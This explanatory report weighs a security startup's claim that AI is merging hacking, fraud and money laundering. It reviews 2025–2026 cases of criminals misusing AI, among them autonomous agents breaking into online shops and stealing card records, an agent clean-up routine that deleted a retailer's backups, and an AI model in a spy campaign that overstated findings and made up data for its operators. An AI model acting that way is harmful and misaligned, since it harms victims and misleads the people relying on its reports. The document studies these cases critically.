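# Overwatch's $15 million funding round and the claim that AI is merging fraud, hacking and money laundering

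## The company, the funding round and the claim

Overwatch, or Overwatch Data, is a New York startup that sells AI-based monitoring of digital crime to banks, payment companies and other businesses. In October 2026, news came out that it had raised $15 million from investors. Its chief executive, Arjun Bisen, used the occasion to argue that attackers now use AI to blend hacking, fraud and money laundering into one threat, and that companies should therefore stop defending against them separately. This merger claim matters beyond Overwatch because banks and card networks still organise much of their staff and budget around the divisions that Bisen thinks have disappeared.

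### The round and who paid for it

Garfinkle (2026) reported the Series A round in *AI is giving cybercrime a makeover*, published in Fortune on 26 October. Startups raise money in stages, usually a small seed round followed by larger rounds named by letter, and investors receive shares in each. The Series A generally pays for expansion once a company has a product that some customers want. The amount raised is not revenue from customers, as Market Business News notes in *Rein Security raises $25 million to protect enterprise AI agents*, an article on a different security startup. Garfinkle gives neither Overwatch's revenue nor the valuation at which the investors bought in, so the $15 million is a poor guide to the size of the business.

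Mouro Capital led the round, which normally means it negotiated the terms and invested the most. Visa Ventures and Capital One Ventures also invested. Both are corporate venture arms, units that companies (here a card network and a bank) use to buy stakes in startups, partly for the financial return and partly for an early look at technology they may want to use.

Mouro grew out of Santander Innoventures, the venture arm that Banco Santander set up in 2014 with $100 million. FF News' *Santander spins out its fintech venture capital arm* reports that the bank later turned the unit into a separately managed firm. The managers choose the investments, but Santander still supplies the money. Bogoslaw (2026), in *Mouro Capital expands beyond Santander with Fund III*, describes the bank as the firm's only limited partner (a supplier of a fund's capital) since it began, though Mouro was about to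 look for others. Santander also put up the whole $400 million for the first close of Mouro's third fund, as Tech.eu's *Mouro Capital secures $400M first close for latest fund* (2026) reported in May. All three investors that Fortune named in the new round therefore draw on the money of a bank or a card network.

Most of the customers also come from finance. Garfinkle lists Visa, Capital One, the payment app Cash App, the online lender SoFi, the payment processor Stripe and the delivery company DoorDash. Visa and Capital One are both customers and investors. A continuing customer usually knows a product better than an outside investor does, so its decision to buy shares is some evidence of the product's value. But once it holds shares, it also gains when the company does well, so its name on the customer list is no longer an independent endorsement.

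### From news alerts to AI agents

Fortune credits Bisen and Zara Perumal, the chief technology officer, with founding Overwatch in 2022. Older pages from closer to the company include a third founder, Tad Mielnicki, then the chief operating officer. Bisen's launch post on the site of Y Combinator, an accelerator that invests small sums in young companies and coaches them for a few months, opens with "Tad, Zara and I". Bisen used nearly the same wording when the company launched on Product Hunt, a site where makers show off new software, under Seibel's listing *Overwatch Data*. Google's profile of the startup, *Cyber superheroes*, also says all three founded it together. A startup directory's entry, *Overwatch*, lists only Bisen and Perumal as founders, but it seems to reproduce a newer version of the Y Combinator page. The early pages are first-hand and agree with one another, so the company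 probably started with three founders. Mielnicki no longer appears in the public accounts, and neither Fortune nor the directory gives a reason.

All three had worked in security or risk. As an Australian diplomat, Bisen worked on the country's Cyber Engagement Strategy, then studied at Harvard on a Fulbright scholarship and led risk teams at Stripe and Google Search. Perumal studied AI and cybersecurity at MIT, including malware detection, then joined Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks state-backed hackers. Mielnicki had spent time with the US Department of Defense and had already founded two technology companies, including Second Front Systems. The idea was Bisen's, according to the episode notes of the podcast Hackers to Founders. Google says Bisen suggested that Perumal do the same work she was doing at the Threat Analysis Group, but for anyone who wanted it.

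Overwatch first sold a monitoring service that had little to do with stolen cards. In its launch post on Y Combinator's site, the company offered to monitor news and satellite imagery for events that might affect a customer's operations, supply chain or reputation. On Product Hunt, it pitched the service as a step up from Google Alerts and showed a sample account made up for Delta Airlines. In the Google profile, Perumal counted natural disasters, ethnic tensions, the protection of prominent people, financial fraud, and attacks on schools and hospitals as digital risk, and hoped to build "the Netflix of enterprise risk".

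The narrowing shows in edits to Bisen's biography. In the older version, Bisen analysed "geopolitical and economic risk" as a diplomat and founded Overwatch to help risk teams get ahead of "emerging risks". In the directory's copy, economic risk has become cyber risk, and the emerging risks are now "cyber, fraud, and financial crime risks". Y Combinator's current listing gives the company 14 employees and describes AI agents for fraud, cyber and security teams. (An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task with little human direction.) According to Bisen's account in the notes to Cult Products' *Building Overwatch* (2026), risk work at Google, at Stripe and in government was manual and fragmented, and the company gained traction by concentrating on uses that it could repeat from one customer to the next.

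The merger claim is therefore a sales argument as well as an observation, and it took its present shape while Overwatch was working out what banks would pay for. That doesn't count against it, since founders who follow their customers may well learn what the real problems are.

They paid enough to attract a seed round. The only public source found for its terms is second-hand. *Overwatch* (2026), a profile in the Brand Intelligence Database, an aggregator of company data, puts the round at $7.38 million in February 2025. It lists PruVen Capital as the lead investor, alongside New Era Capital, Y Combinator and Pathlight Ventures, and puts total funding after the round at $8 million. Fortune also lists PruVen, New Era and Y Combinator as backers. If the aggregator is right, the Series A takes the total to about $23 million. Google had earlier given the founders money through its Latino Founders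 Fund without taking any shares.

### One stolen card

The merger claim concerns hacking, fraud and money laundering, terms that people in the industry use loosely. Hacking here means gaining access to a computer system or account without permission. Fraud means obtaining money or goods by deception, including by using someone else's card or account details. A scam is a fraud in which the criminal persuades the victim to make the payment. Money laundering means hiding the criminal origin of money so that someone can spend it.

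Banks tend to have a separate team for each of these. A security team guards the bank's systems. A fraud team watches payments and tries to stop fraudulent ones, often within a second or so. An anti-money-laundering team looks for customers who may be moving criminal money, which the law requires even when the bank itself stands to lose nothing. An invented example shows how one theft passes from team to team.

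A hacker breaks into a small shoe shop's website and plants a card skimmer, malicious code that copies the card details customers enter at the checkout. A customer buys a pair of boots, the payment goes through and the boots arrive. Her bank's security team sees nothing, because nobody has touched the bank's systems. Only the shop, or whoever runs its website, could notice the skimmer.

The thief then sells her card details in a batch with a few thousand others. The market may be a website or a channel on the messaging app Telegram. Perumal discussed Telegram fraud marketplaces in *OSINT and Financial Crime*, an episode of the podcast AI SPY. Selling stolen card details is usually a crime in itself, and US federal law treats it as a form of fraud. Within the bank, only the threat intelligence staff, if there are any, have a chance of seeing the sale. They gather information about attackers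 and their plans to help possible victims act early. The first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it, so an analyst who finds the batch on offer can sometimes work out whose customers are in it and have the cards cancelled. A company like Overwatch has most to offer at this stage.

The buyer tests which cards still work by making a one-dollar charge on a website with weak checks, such as a charity's donation page. Even a charge that small is fraud, and it is the first event the bank's fraud team can see in its own payment data. A few hundred such charges at the same charity within an hour are a much stronger sign of card testing than a single charge.

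The card works, and the buyer uses it to order an $800 phone for delivery to an accomplice. This is fraud again, so it falls to the fraud team. If the payment gets through, the customer will dispute it when she reads her statement, and the bank will refund her and often reclaim the money from the shop that sold the phone. The fraud team may also notice that many of that month's victims had bought shoes from the same website, which may lead to the skimmer's discovery weeks after the thief installed it.

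The accomplice sells the phone online for $550, and the buyer pays by bank transfer. This step, called the cash-out, turns stolen data or account access into money the criminal can use. The transfer goes to a mule account, which receives and passes on criminal money. Its holder may be a recruit, a dupe or an invented person. The holder keeps $50 and sends $500 to a second account, from which somebody buys cryptocurrency. Moving the money this way is money laundering. The anti-money-laundering team at the mule's bank might notice a new account in which money never stays overnight, and might report it to the authorities, but nothing in the transfers links them to a card or a shoe shop.

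So one theft involved hacking, several acts of fraud and money laundering, and it fell to three or four different teams. It also ran through at least four companies: the shoe shop, the bank that issued the card, the phone shop and the mule's bank. That complicates the case for merging teams. Merging a bank's security, fraud and anti-money-laundering teams would help them connect the batch on Telegram with the one-dollar charges, which could be very useful. But it would not connect either of them with the mule account, which is probably at another bank.

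Many criminal schemes don't involve all three of fraud, hacking and money laundering. A scammer who talks a pensioner into sending money to a mule account commits fraud and begins laundering the proceeds without hacking anything. A ransomware gang breaks in, extorts a payment and launders it without using a stolen card. The three crimes can occur together, but how often they do is an empirical question.

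### What Bisen argues

Bisen says a thief sets out to "smash and grab, move money away", not to do a cybersecurity exploit. Defenders draw the boundaries between cybersecurity, fraud and money laundering. Bisen told Garfinkle that "Attackers are using AI to blend all those into one thing", and that the idea that the three are separate has "disappeared". In Garfinkle's paraphrase, Bisen concludes that companies need to deal with cyberattacks and fraud together.

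Visa, which is both an investor in Overwatch and a customer, makes nearly the same argument. Its paper *Adaptive by design* presents the convergence of cyber, fraud and financial crime as one of the most important structural shifts under way, and recommends systems that link signals across all of them. Sardine, which sells software against fraud and financial crime, says in *Should Fraud and Cybersecurity Teams Converge?* that the industry rediscovers this question every few years, usually to the annoyance of both teams, but that something has changed in the last couple of years. Its example starts with credential stuffing, in which criminals try stolen usernames and passwords on many other sites until some work. This gives them control of accounts, which leads to fraud. All three companies sell protection against crime, so their agreement that customers need broader protection is weaker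 evidence than it would be if one of them stood to lose by it. They do see a lot of crime, though, and may be right.

The merger claim has three parts, and they need different evidence.

The first is overlap, in which the same criminals or supply chains carry out hacking, fraud and laundering together. This could mean that a single crew does everything from the skimmer to the cryptocurrency, or that specialists each handle one step and sell to the next, as with the stolen card above. Bisen's stories are closer to the second. Bisen describes a trade in criminal software, including tools for sending scam texts and collecting stolen logins. This trade is part of what the industry calls crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools, data and labour to other criminals. Bisen also mentions websites for bookshops and computer repair outfits that turned out to have links to gambling and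 the movement of illegal cash. A market like this links the three crimes in a chain, though separate people commit them.

Seized servers, court records and traced payments could establish overlap if they showed the same people or suppliers at several steps. Evidence that most hackers had nothing to do with any later fraud, or that most losses came from scams that needed no hacking, would count against it. Because investigators publish striking cases, those cases can show that overlap happens but not how common it is.

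The second part of the claim is that AI has made combining these crimes more common or much cheaper. This does not follow from the fact that they overlap. In 2008 the US Department of Justice charged eleven people over the theft and sale of more than 40 million card numbers from retailers including the owner of the clothing chain T.J. Maxx. Prosecutors accused the ring of hacking into the retailers' networks, selling some of the numbers, using others to empty cash machines, and laundering the proceeds through online currencies and bank accounts in Eastern Europe. The alleged scheme combined hacking, fraud and money laundering long before chatbots could have helped. Bisen's remark about the thief who just wants to smash, grab and move the money would have applied equally to that ring, so it is evidence that the crimes overlap but not that AI plays a role.

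To show that AI is the cause, someone would have to compare the same attack with and without AI, or the habits of criminal groups before and after good language models became cheap. The strongest evidence would be a group that used to pay others for hacking or laundering and now does that work itself with AI. Evidence that criminals used AI for only one step, such as writing scam messages, and handled the rest as before would count against this claim. So would evidence that the overlap between fraud, hacking and laundering had grown mainly for other reasons, such as instant bank transfers, cryptocurrency or Telegram.

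Most of the evidence Bisen offered Fortune suggests that crime is getting cheaper, which is different from fraud, hacking and money laundering merging. Bisen, citing Mastercard, said a scam attempt now costs less than $3. If so, there will be more scams, but a lower cost doesn't tie them more closely to hacking. Bisen's example of speed and scale was the theft of details from more than 600,000 cards, but the account stops before anyone has spent or laundered a dollar. Bisen also repeated the claim that cybercrime is the world's third-largest economy, while doubting the numbers, but that claim is only about size. Visa's *Digital defense* makes the same claim without the doubt, comparing an estimate of $10.5 trillion in damages for 2025 with the gross domestic product of countries. Damages and output are different quantities. If a hospital spends a million dollars recovering from an attack,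 that is a million dollars in damage even if the attacker earned nothing.

The third part, joint defence, is the advice that security, fraud and anti-money-laundering work should be done together, and Overwatch's customers pay to act on it. The advice depends on the crimes overlapping, since there is little point in pooling information about unrelated crimes, but it hardly depends on AI being the cause. If hacking feeds fraud and fraud feeds laundering, a warning from one team is useful to the next whether or not the attacker used a language model, and a bank could have made the case for joint teams in 2008. AI might add urgency by shortening the time between the theft of a card and its use.

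Overlap between the crimes does not prove that banks should fight them jointly, either. Insurers cover fire and burglary in one policy, but the fire brigade and the police remain separate services. Merging a bank's teams may dilute their specialist skills, and the law restricts whom a bank may tell about a customer it has reported for suspected laundering. The most useful evidence would be a comparison between banks with joint and separate teams, or of the same bank before and after a merger of its teams, showing that the joint arrangement stopped more crime or lost less money for the same spending. If joint teams did no better, or if the gain came from sharing data between banks without changing the teams inside them, the advice to combine defences would need to change even if the crimes clearly overlap.

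## Attacks reconstructed from the criminals' own servers and accounts

A criminal's own server is better evidence of overlap than a victim's records, because it can hold the tools, the instructions and the stolen data in one place. In 2026 security companies found several servers belonging to criminals who used AI. One of these servers is almost certainly the origin of Bisen's main example, the theft of details from more than 600,000 cards. Garfinkle gives no source for the story, but the figures match those Gambit Security published on 22 September, about a month before the Fortune article.

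### One operator and three AI tools

Gambit obtained a staging server, the computer on which an attacker keeps tools and stolen data. The attacker had left it open to the internet, according to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026). In *Autonomous AI Agents are breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers*, Sela (2026) used the server's contents to reconstruct a campaign against hundreds of online shops. A single operator ran the campaign with three open-source AI tools. It began in July and was still running when the report came out.

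Strix looks for weaknesses in websites. It is normally used for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems and find the holes before criminals do. Cairn takes a target and an objective, such as administrator access, and works for hours until it succeeds, runs out of time or is stopped. Hermes, a general-purpose AI agent, coordinated the campaign by launching and steering the break-ins, and it did some of the hacking itself. Each tool needs a language model to drive it. The operator rented models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek for Strix and Cairn, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for Hermes. The AI probably cost between $12,000 and $18,000 in total.

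In the last nine days of August, Strix scanned 138 hosts (computers reachable over the internet). It did 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours, averaging more than three scans at once. Some of the results went to Cairn for the next stage. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees". These figures don't give a success rate, because someone had deleted 57 of the projects and Gambit could examine only the other 48. When the agents got in, they usually needed less than a day. Sela lists a major US airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company among the victims, but says only that the operator had "some level of access" to their assets.

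A person still directed the agents, typing 1,951 short instructions to Hermes in Chinese over 260 sessions, or seven to eight a session. Some told the agent to start an attack, and others suggested a general next step or what to do once inside. The agents did most of the remaining work. According to the Japanese technology site @IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担*, they took part in every stage from choosing targets to planting card skimmers on checkout pages. In one case they got from a shop's public website into its database and could then decrypt the stored card numbers. Stanislav Kazanov, a risk specialist quoted in iAfrica's *One Operator, 1,951 Prompts, 600,000 Card Records*, thinks the same work would once have needed a team of hackers. His judgement seems reasonable, though nobody has measured it.

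The agents also destroyed data, in some cases on the operator's orders. Hermes held written instructions for erasing a shop's original card records after copying them, and @IT reports that the logs contain commands to do so. The deletion of 180 tables at a bicycle retailer looks more like an accident. A clean-up routine was supposed to remove only the working tables that the agents had created, but its criteria were so broad that it also deleted the administrators' backups. The effect on the shop is close to sabotage, and banks' fraud figures will not include the cost.

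### What Gambit could check

Gambit had three kinds of evidence, some more reliable than others. The stolen card files and attack tools were on the server, where Gambit's analysts could inspect them. The skimmers were either still live on the victims' websites or visible in the records of services that scan the web. The rest came from the logs, including the agents' own reports of what they had achieved. Sela accepts many of these reports because the ones Gambit could check were accurate, but says a few errors are possible.

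That policy is defensible but a little lenient, because AI agents sometimes report successes that never happened. When Anthropic described a Chinese espionage campaign run largely by Claude in November 2025, it said that the model had overstated its findings to its operators and sometimes made up data. Gambit did look for supporting traces, such as servers' responses to the agents' commands, before believing a report. It had files to support the claim that the operator took more than 600,000 card records, but some of the 27 companies counted as compromised may be included largely because an agent reported success.

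Accounts of the campaign differ on how many sites had skimmers. The summary at the top of Sela's report mentions five companies. @IT says the operator ordered skimmers at 27 or more companies and that Gambit confirmed them at 19, with over 100 related sites also infected. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) also reports 19 confirmed victims and more than 100 other websites. Playtech's *Hackerii folosesc inteligența artificială pentru a fura datele cardurilor bancare* puts the total at 119 sites.

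Most of these numbers are consistent. Nineteen confirmed victims and about a hundred other sites make 119, and 27 is the number of orders to plant a skimmer, some of which may have failed. The figure of five is harder to explain, but it may cover a narrower period or be left over from an earlier count in what Sela calls an interim report. Nineteen is probably the safest figure for companies whose shops this operator infected, since the other hundred or so sites seem less closely connected to the operator.

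Gambit contacted many of the victims and worked with the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks attacks, to take the operator's servers down. But the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare said new servers kept appearing, according to InternetUA.

The card issuers also needed a warning. Playtech reports that fraud-prevention specialists helped Gambit check the card data and notify the banks, but does not name them. Overwatch may have been one of them, since it sells this kind of work and Bisen used the case as an example a month later. But Bisen could have simply read about it, so the case doesn't prove what Overwatch can do. It is still a small example of joint defence, because hacking specialists' findings reached the banks, which could cancel the cards. It would be useful to know how many cards the banks cancelled and how much fraud that prevented.

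### Two shops, or twenty-seven payment sites

Bisen says the attacker compromised 27 payment sites, skimmed every card that customers used on them, and collected more than 600,000 cards. According to Gambit, the attacker gained some access to 27 companies, but the cards came from just two of them. @IT reports that 488,372 of the cards, or 79 percent, were American, which implies a total of about 618,000.

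The agents probably took the 600,000 card records from the shops' databases rather than with skimmers. Sela lists the records separately from the skimmers, and the instructions were to copy and then erase card tables. Copying a database can yield years of customers' cards in an afternoon, while a skimmer collects them one at a time as customers pay. Nobody has published a count of the cards that the skimmers collected.

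If 27 shops had each lost about 20,000 cards, AI agents would have made ordinary break-ins reliably profitable. Two very large hauls and 25 compromises of unknown value look more like a search in which most break-ins yield little. The pattern also supports iAfrica's recommendation that small shops use payment pages hosted by a specialist company, so that card numbers never touch their own systems and they have no store of them to lose. This basic security measure would help whether or not a bank merges its teams.

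Bisen's retelling isn't the only inaccurate one. iAfrica attributes the whole campaign's costs and all 1,951 instructions to the five days in September, although the operator had been working since July. TechRadar's *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* says Gambit believes the attackers are Chinese, whereas Constantin says Gambit ties the campaign to no country. The operator wrote in Chinese, which is about the only evidence of a link to China.

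Whether this case supports the merger claim depends on what happened to the cards afterwards. @IT describes the skimmers as the stage at which the operator used AI to make money, but neither its long account nor Bisen's retelling mentions a sale, a purchase with a stolen card or a mule account. It's a fair guess that fraud followed, since stolen card numbers have few other uses. That laundering followed too is a further guess that depends on the first. Bisen's best story is therefore good evidence that AI agents can do most of the work in a hacking campaign, but poor evidence that attackers are combining hacking with fraud and money laundering.

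Skimming is also an old crime. When Mastercard launched a threat intelligence service in 2025, it said that malicious domains it had helped to identify had affected nearly 9,500 online shops over six months, and linked them to an estimated $120 million of fraud. Those figures cover skimming by any method. They support the claim that hacking and fraud overlap, because they confirm that hacked shops lead to card fraud on a large scale. The 119 sites are few compared with those 9,500 shops, but many for somebody working alone for less than three months.

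### Cards packed for sale

A second campaign using two of the same tools came to light on 30 November, when the threat intelligence company SOCRadar published its analysis of another exposed server. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarises the findings. Between 17 and 25 November, an operator used Strix to examine 26 companies that process payments or run affiliate schemes. SOCRadar thinks, with only medium confidence, that Cairn then extracted the data. Three payment processors lost 737,793 card numbers between them.

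Processors are a richer target than shops because each one handles payments for many merchants. About 97 percent of the Australian cards in the haul matched the billing data of a single British payment gateway, according to iTnews' *AI agents helped steal 93,000 Australian card numbers*. A customer's card details could be stolen without anyone hacking the customer's bank or the shop.

Of the 737,793 cards, 400,250 had not expired and 184,965 came with the security code that many online shops ask for. TecnoAndroid's *Carte di pagamento rubate con agenti IA* reports that 92,356 cards, an eighth of the total, were unexpired and had a code. A thief could use these most easily, but even they may be inactive, because SOCRadar checked that the numbers had a valid structure but did not ask the card networks whether the accounts were live.

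This operator came closer to fraud than Gambit's did. The stolen records were in files with the same columns that illicit card shops use, which suggests that someone meant to sell them. SOCRadar has not seen them on sale, and nobody knows whether anyone has used them. Again there is no sign of laundering, although the robbed processors served businesses such as online betting, grey-market medicines and cryptocurrency, and an agent flagged that one target might be criminal infrastructure. If the agent was right, the operator was stealing from people who may launder money, rather than working with them.

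The same person may have run both campaigns, but the tools are free, so two people could easily have chosen them independently. That would be more worrying, because it would mean the method is spreading.

### Break-ins with no fraud in sight

Several other cases involve AI and hacking but not fraud or money laundering. In February 2026 Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, described one in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*. A Russian-speaking operator, either one person or a small group, had broken into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. (A firewall controls traffic into and out of a company's network.) The operator used commercial AI services to plan the attacks, write tools and work out commands. Amazon judged the operator only moderately skilled. The attacks succeeded against weakly protected devices, and the operator moved on from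 networks that were properly defended.

Amazon thought attacks on this scale would previously have required a larger and more skilled team, which supports the idea that AI makes hacking cheaper. But the intrusions looked like preparation for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. That is extortion rather than fraud, and Amazon saw no money laundering.

In the same month, Gambit reported that a hacker had used Claude in December 2025 and January 2026 to find weaknesses in Mexican government systems and automate the theft of data, taking about 150 gigabytes. The stolen data included material related to 195 million taxpayer records. That is more than Mexico's population, so many people must appear more than once or have left the rolls. Some of the agencies disputed that they had been breached. Tax and civil records would be very useful for impersonating people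 to banks, but nobody showed that the hacker or a buyer used them that way. The case therefore counts as hacking and as a possible source of data for fraud.

Two further reports from Gambit help show what AI contributes. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* describes hackers using the AI agent in Cursor, a programming tool, to explore networks and attempt break-ins. Many of the agent's commands failed at first, and the hackers refined their instructions until some worked. Sela told Reuters that the AI had probably made them 30 to 50 percent faster. None of these cases offers a closer comparison of hacking with and without AI, but this is one expert's estimate of how much faster the same hackers did the same job.

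The other report covers three unrelated attackers, including a suspected ransomware operator who used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, during intrusions into six organisations. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* explains that attackers in these cases used AI to pick out valuable business information as well as to write code. This is more relevant to the merger claim than faster break-ins, because a hacker who didn't understand accounts or contracts used to need help from someone who did, or had to guess what the stolen files were worth. If AI supplies that knowledge, one person can do more of the work of turning access into money. AI could in principle also supply the knowledge needed for fraud and laundering, but these cases don't show it doing so.

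Cryptocurrency theft can skip fraud and go straight from hacking to laundering, because a thief who gets into a wallet can take the money directly, without using a card or tricking anyone into paying. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, found the exposed files of a Chinese-speaking operator who ran a group of AI coding agents against targets across the internet and, separately, against cryptocurrency organisations.

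### The gift-card thief

The best example of a single operator combining crimes has had much less attention than the card thefts. Cybernews' *Careless hacker leaves gift card fraud blueprint open* describes a server that its researchers found in July 2026 and the operation behind it, which had run since at least March. The operator targeted websites where people sell each other unwanted gift cards. A seller uploads a picture of the card, and whoever sees the code first can spend it. The operator had looked at 58 such sites and three cryptocurrency exchanges, and had written programs to watch for new uploads on ten of them. The server held nearly 4,000 captured gift card images from one site alone.

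As a sideline, the operator had taken over ten accounts for a phone-repair tool and was selling services from them at inflated prices through an automated Telegram account. A database on the server listed 341 transactions connected with this scheme. One person, or perhaps a small group, was breaking into systems, stealing property and selling some of what that access provided, so hacking, fraud and cash-out overlap fairly directly in this case. Only laundering is missing, and gift cards need less of it than bank transfers do because they work much like cash.

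AI's part is much less clear. Cybernews says that Claude was the main AI agent in the workflow but doesn't specify which tasks it did. An ordinary program can watch a website for new pictures, and a competent programmer could have written one years ago. Claude may have made the whole scheme possible for an operator who lacked that skill, or it may only have saved a few days of work. The published evidence doesn't settle which, and the answer matters a great deal to the claim that AI is causing the overlap.

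### A stolen card and a spy campaign

In the card thefts, hacking comes before fraud, but Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company that Mastercard owns, has described a case in which the order may have been reversed. Its report *The $0 Transaction That Signaled a Nation-State Cyberattack* follows one stolen payment card through the autumn of 2025. Someone tested the card on 28 September and again on 10 October at a merchant that a card-testing service was abusing. Two more tests followed on 21 October, which the analysts take as a sign that the card had changed hands. The next day someone tried to use it to spend about $200 on Anthropic's platform, and Anthropic blocked the payment.

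Recorded Future connects this with the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November. If the connection holds, spies used the ordinary market in stolen cards to pay for anonymous access to an AI model they meant to hack with. The card fraud could have given a bank's fraud team an early sign of a state-backed attack.

The analysts admit that they cannot definitively link the card to the campaign, but say that the timing "aligned precisely". The match was not exact. Anthropic says it detected the campaign in mid-September and banned accounts over the following ten days or so. The card was first tested around the end of that period, and the attempted purchase came almost a month later. The spies may have been trying to regain access, but an ordinary fraudster who wanted to use Claude without paying would have left the same record. Recorded Future itself expects personal gain to remain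 the motive for most card fraud.

That leaves an attempted fraud of $200, with no laundering, and with hacking only if one accepts the link. AI was what the buyer wanted, so the case provides very little evidence on whether AI tools help criminals combine fraud, hacking and laundering.

### What the AI developers see

AI companies can read what a suspected criminal asked their own models to do, but they usually can't see what the criminal does after the conversation ends. An investigator with access to a server can see one operator's work across every model and tool.

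Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 covers an unusually wide range of crime. One hacker used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Claude analysed the victims' financial records to help set the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. Other people used Claude to improve a shop for stolen cards, create false identities and run a chatbot that helped romance scammers write to their victims. Criminals used one company's model for hacking, fraud and related services, but they were separate people running separate businesses.

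OpenAI's reports on misuse describe more scams. In October 2025 it described networks apparently based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to handle office work. None of that work involved hacking. Overall, OpenAI found that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to check whether something was a scam up to three times as often as scammers used it to run scams.

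In November 2025, Google's threat researchers described a case that came closer to a mixture of crimes. A North Korean group known for stealing cryptocurrency had used Google's Gemini models to research wallets, write messages to lure victims, and try to develop code for the theft. The group was using one AI system for both deception and hacking. But North Korean hackers had combined the two for years, and they have long been among the most practised launderers of stolen cryptocurrency, so AI was added to an operation that already combined these crimes.

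These three reports describe models from 2025, which were much weaker than those criminals could rent a year later. The finding that AI only speeds up old methods may therefore no longer hold for hacking, where the agents in Gambit's case did work that people would have done before. The same change is harder to find in fraud or laundering.

| Case | Hacking | Fraud | Laundering | Work done by AI |
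|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards from online shops (Sela) | Yes | Cards stolen, no use shown | Not shown | Scanning, break-ins, planting skimmers |
| Cards from processors (ThreatRoundup) | Yes | Cards packed as if for sale | Not shown | Scanning, probably extraction |
| Gift cards (Cybernews) | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Main agent, tasks unclear |
| Firewalls (Amazon) | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Planning, tools, commands |
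| Mexican government (Gambit) | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Finding weaknesses, automating theft |
| Seven companies (eSecurity Planet) | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Exploring networks, attempted break-ins |
| Card used at Anthropic (Recorded Future) | Only if the link holds | Attempted | Not shown | None shown; access to AI was the goal |
| Data extortion (Anthropic) | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Break-ins, setting ransoms |
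| Scam networks (OpenAI) | Not shown | Yes | Not shown | Messages, translation, office work |

The laundering column is weaker evidence against the merger claim than it looks, because a server used to break into shops is unlikely to hold records of mule accounts. Alex Ferrer, who investigates cryptocurrency crime, says in iAfrica that merchants, processors, banks, telephone companies and the authorities each hold different pieces of the same attack. If specialists handle the later stages, as in the supply-chain version of overlap, hackers' servers would look just as they do here. The cases don't show that AI has merged laundering with fraud and hacking, but they would be unlikely to show it even if it had.

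### Who gets caught

All of this evidence comes from criminals who mistakenly left files where strangers could read them: Gambit's and SOCRadar's card thieves, the gift-card thief, CloudSEK's operator and the person behind the firewall attacks. Investigators learn much less about careful criminals, and cannot tell from these cases whether such criminals are more skilled, rely less on AI or use it better.

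The criminals' mistakes may even be connected with their use of AI. In April 2026 a market for stolen cards called Jerry's Store exposed its own database, and SC Media's *Hackers accidentally leak database of stolen credit cards* attributes the leak to its owners' heavy reliance on an AI code editor. Somebody who lets an AI tool build a server without understanding the result is more likely to leave it open. AI agents also keep detailed logs of their instructions and actions, which makes a campaign much easier to reconstruct than one a person runs without written records. Both effects would make AI appear more often in published cases than it does in crime generally, so a rise in reports of AI-driven attacks could partly reflect more mistakes by criminals who use AI.

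Gambit is behind four of the investigations described here, so much of what is publicly known depends on one company's methods. Gambit also sells security, and Sela tells readers they need defences that match the speed of AI. Recorded Future ends its story of the $200 payment with an invitation to explore its fraud intelligence products. Recorded Future's owner sells alerts about card testing and, when announcing them, said that the lines between cybercrime and financial crime "continue to blur". Bisen makes the same argument in nearly the same words and also quotes that company's figure on the price of a scam.

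The companies' commercial interest does not mean that they invented the stolen cards. A company that publishes false findings risks its reputation with the customers it wants, and outsiders could see many of Gambit's skimmers for themselves. Commercial interest probably has more effect on which cases the companies write up and on how far their conclusions go beyond the evidence. A routine theft by a hacker who used no AI is less interesting to write about. The AI developers also want to show that they catch abuse, and they can describe only the abuse that they caught.

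Gambit's report leaves no reasonable doubt that one person with rented AI can break into dozens of companies in a week. Nobody knows how many other campaigns went undetected, or how many of those ran without AI.

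## Experiments and estimates of what an attack costs

Bisen told Garfinkle that scamming now costs less than $3 an attack, by Mastercard's figures, and has "basically become zero barrier-to-entry". The figure is Mastercard's, but it is the price of one step in hacking, and many scams involve no hacking. It also covers only the start of a crime. A thief's earnings depend at least as much on how many attempts succeed and what it costs to turn the takings into spendable money.

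### Where the $3 comes from

*AI slashes cost of launching cyberattack to under $3, says Mastercard*, by Kawale and Panda in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, reported the figure on 30 September 2026, about four weeks before the Fortune article. According to the story, Mastercard had found that language models brought the cost of "turning a known software flaw into a working cyberattack" below $3. A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as reading other customers' records, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Some scams, such as texting a pensioner about an unpaid parcel fee, require neither a software flaw nor an exploit.

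The confusion may not have begun with Bisen. Kawale and Panda also write that AI can now identify 86 percent of "AI-planted vulnerabilities", and that this has improved the detection of scams and impersonation. Finding vulnerabilities in code does little to help anyone recognise a fake parcel text, so either Mastercard or the newspaper had probably already confused the two subjects.

The story covers a report about India. In June, Mastercard (2026) had released a similar report on Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which attributed 44 percent of threat activity to attacks on the public, technology and financial sectors. The Indian report gives about 44 percent for the same three sectors. The two reports probably belong to one series, though it is odd that figures for different regions match so closely.

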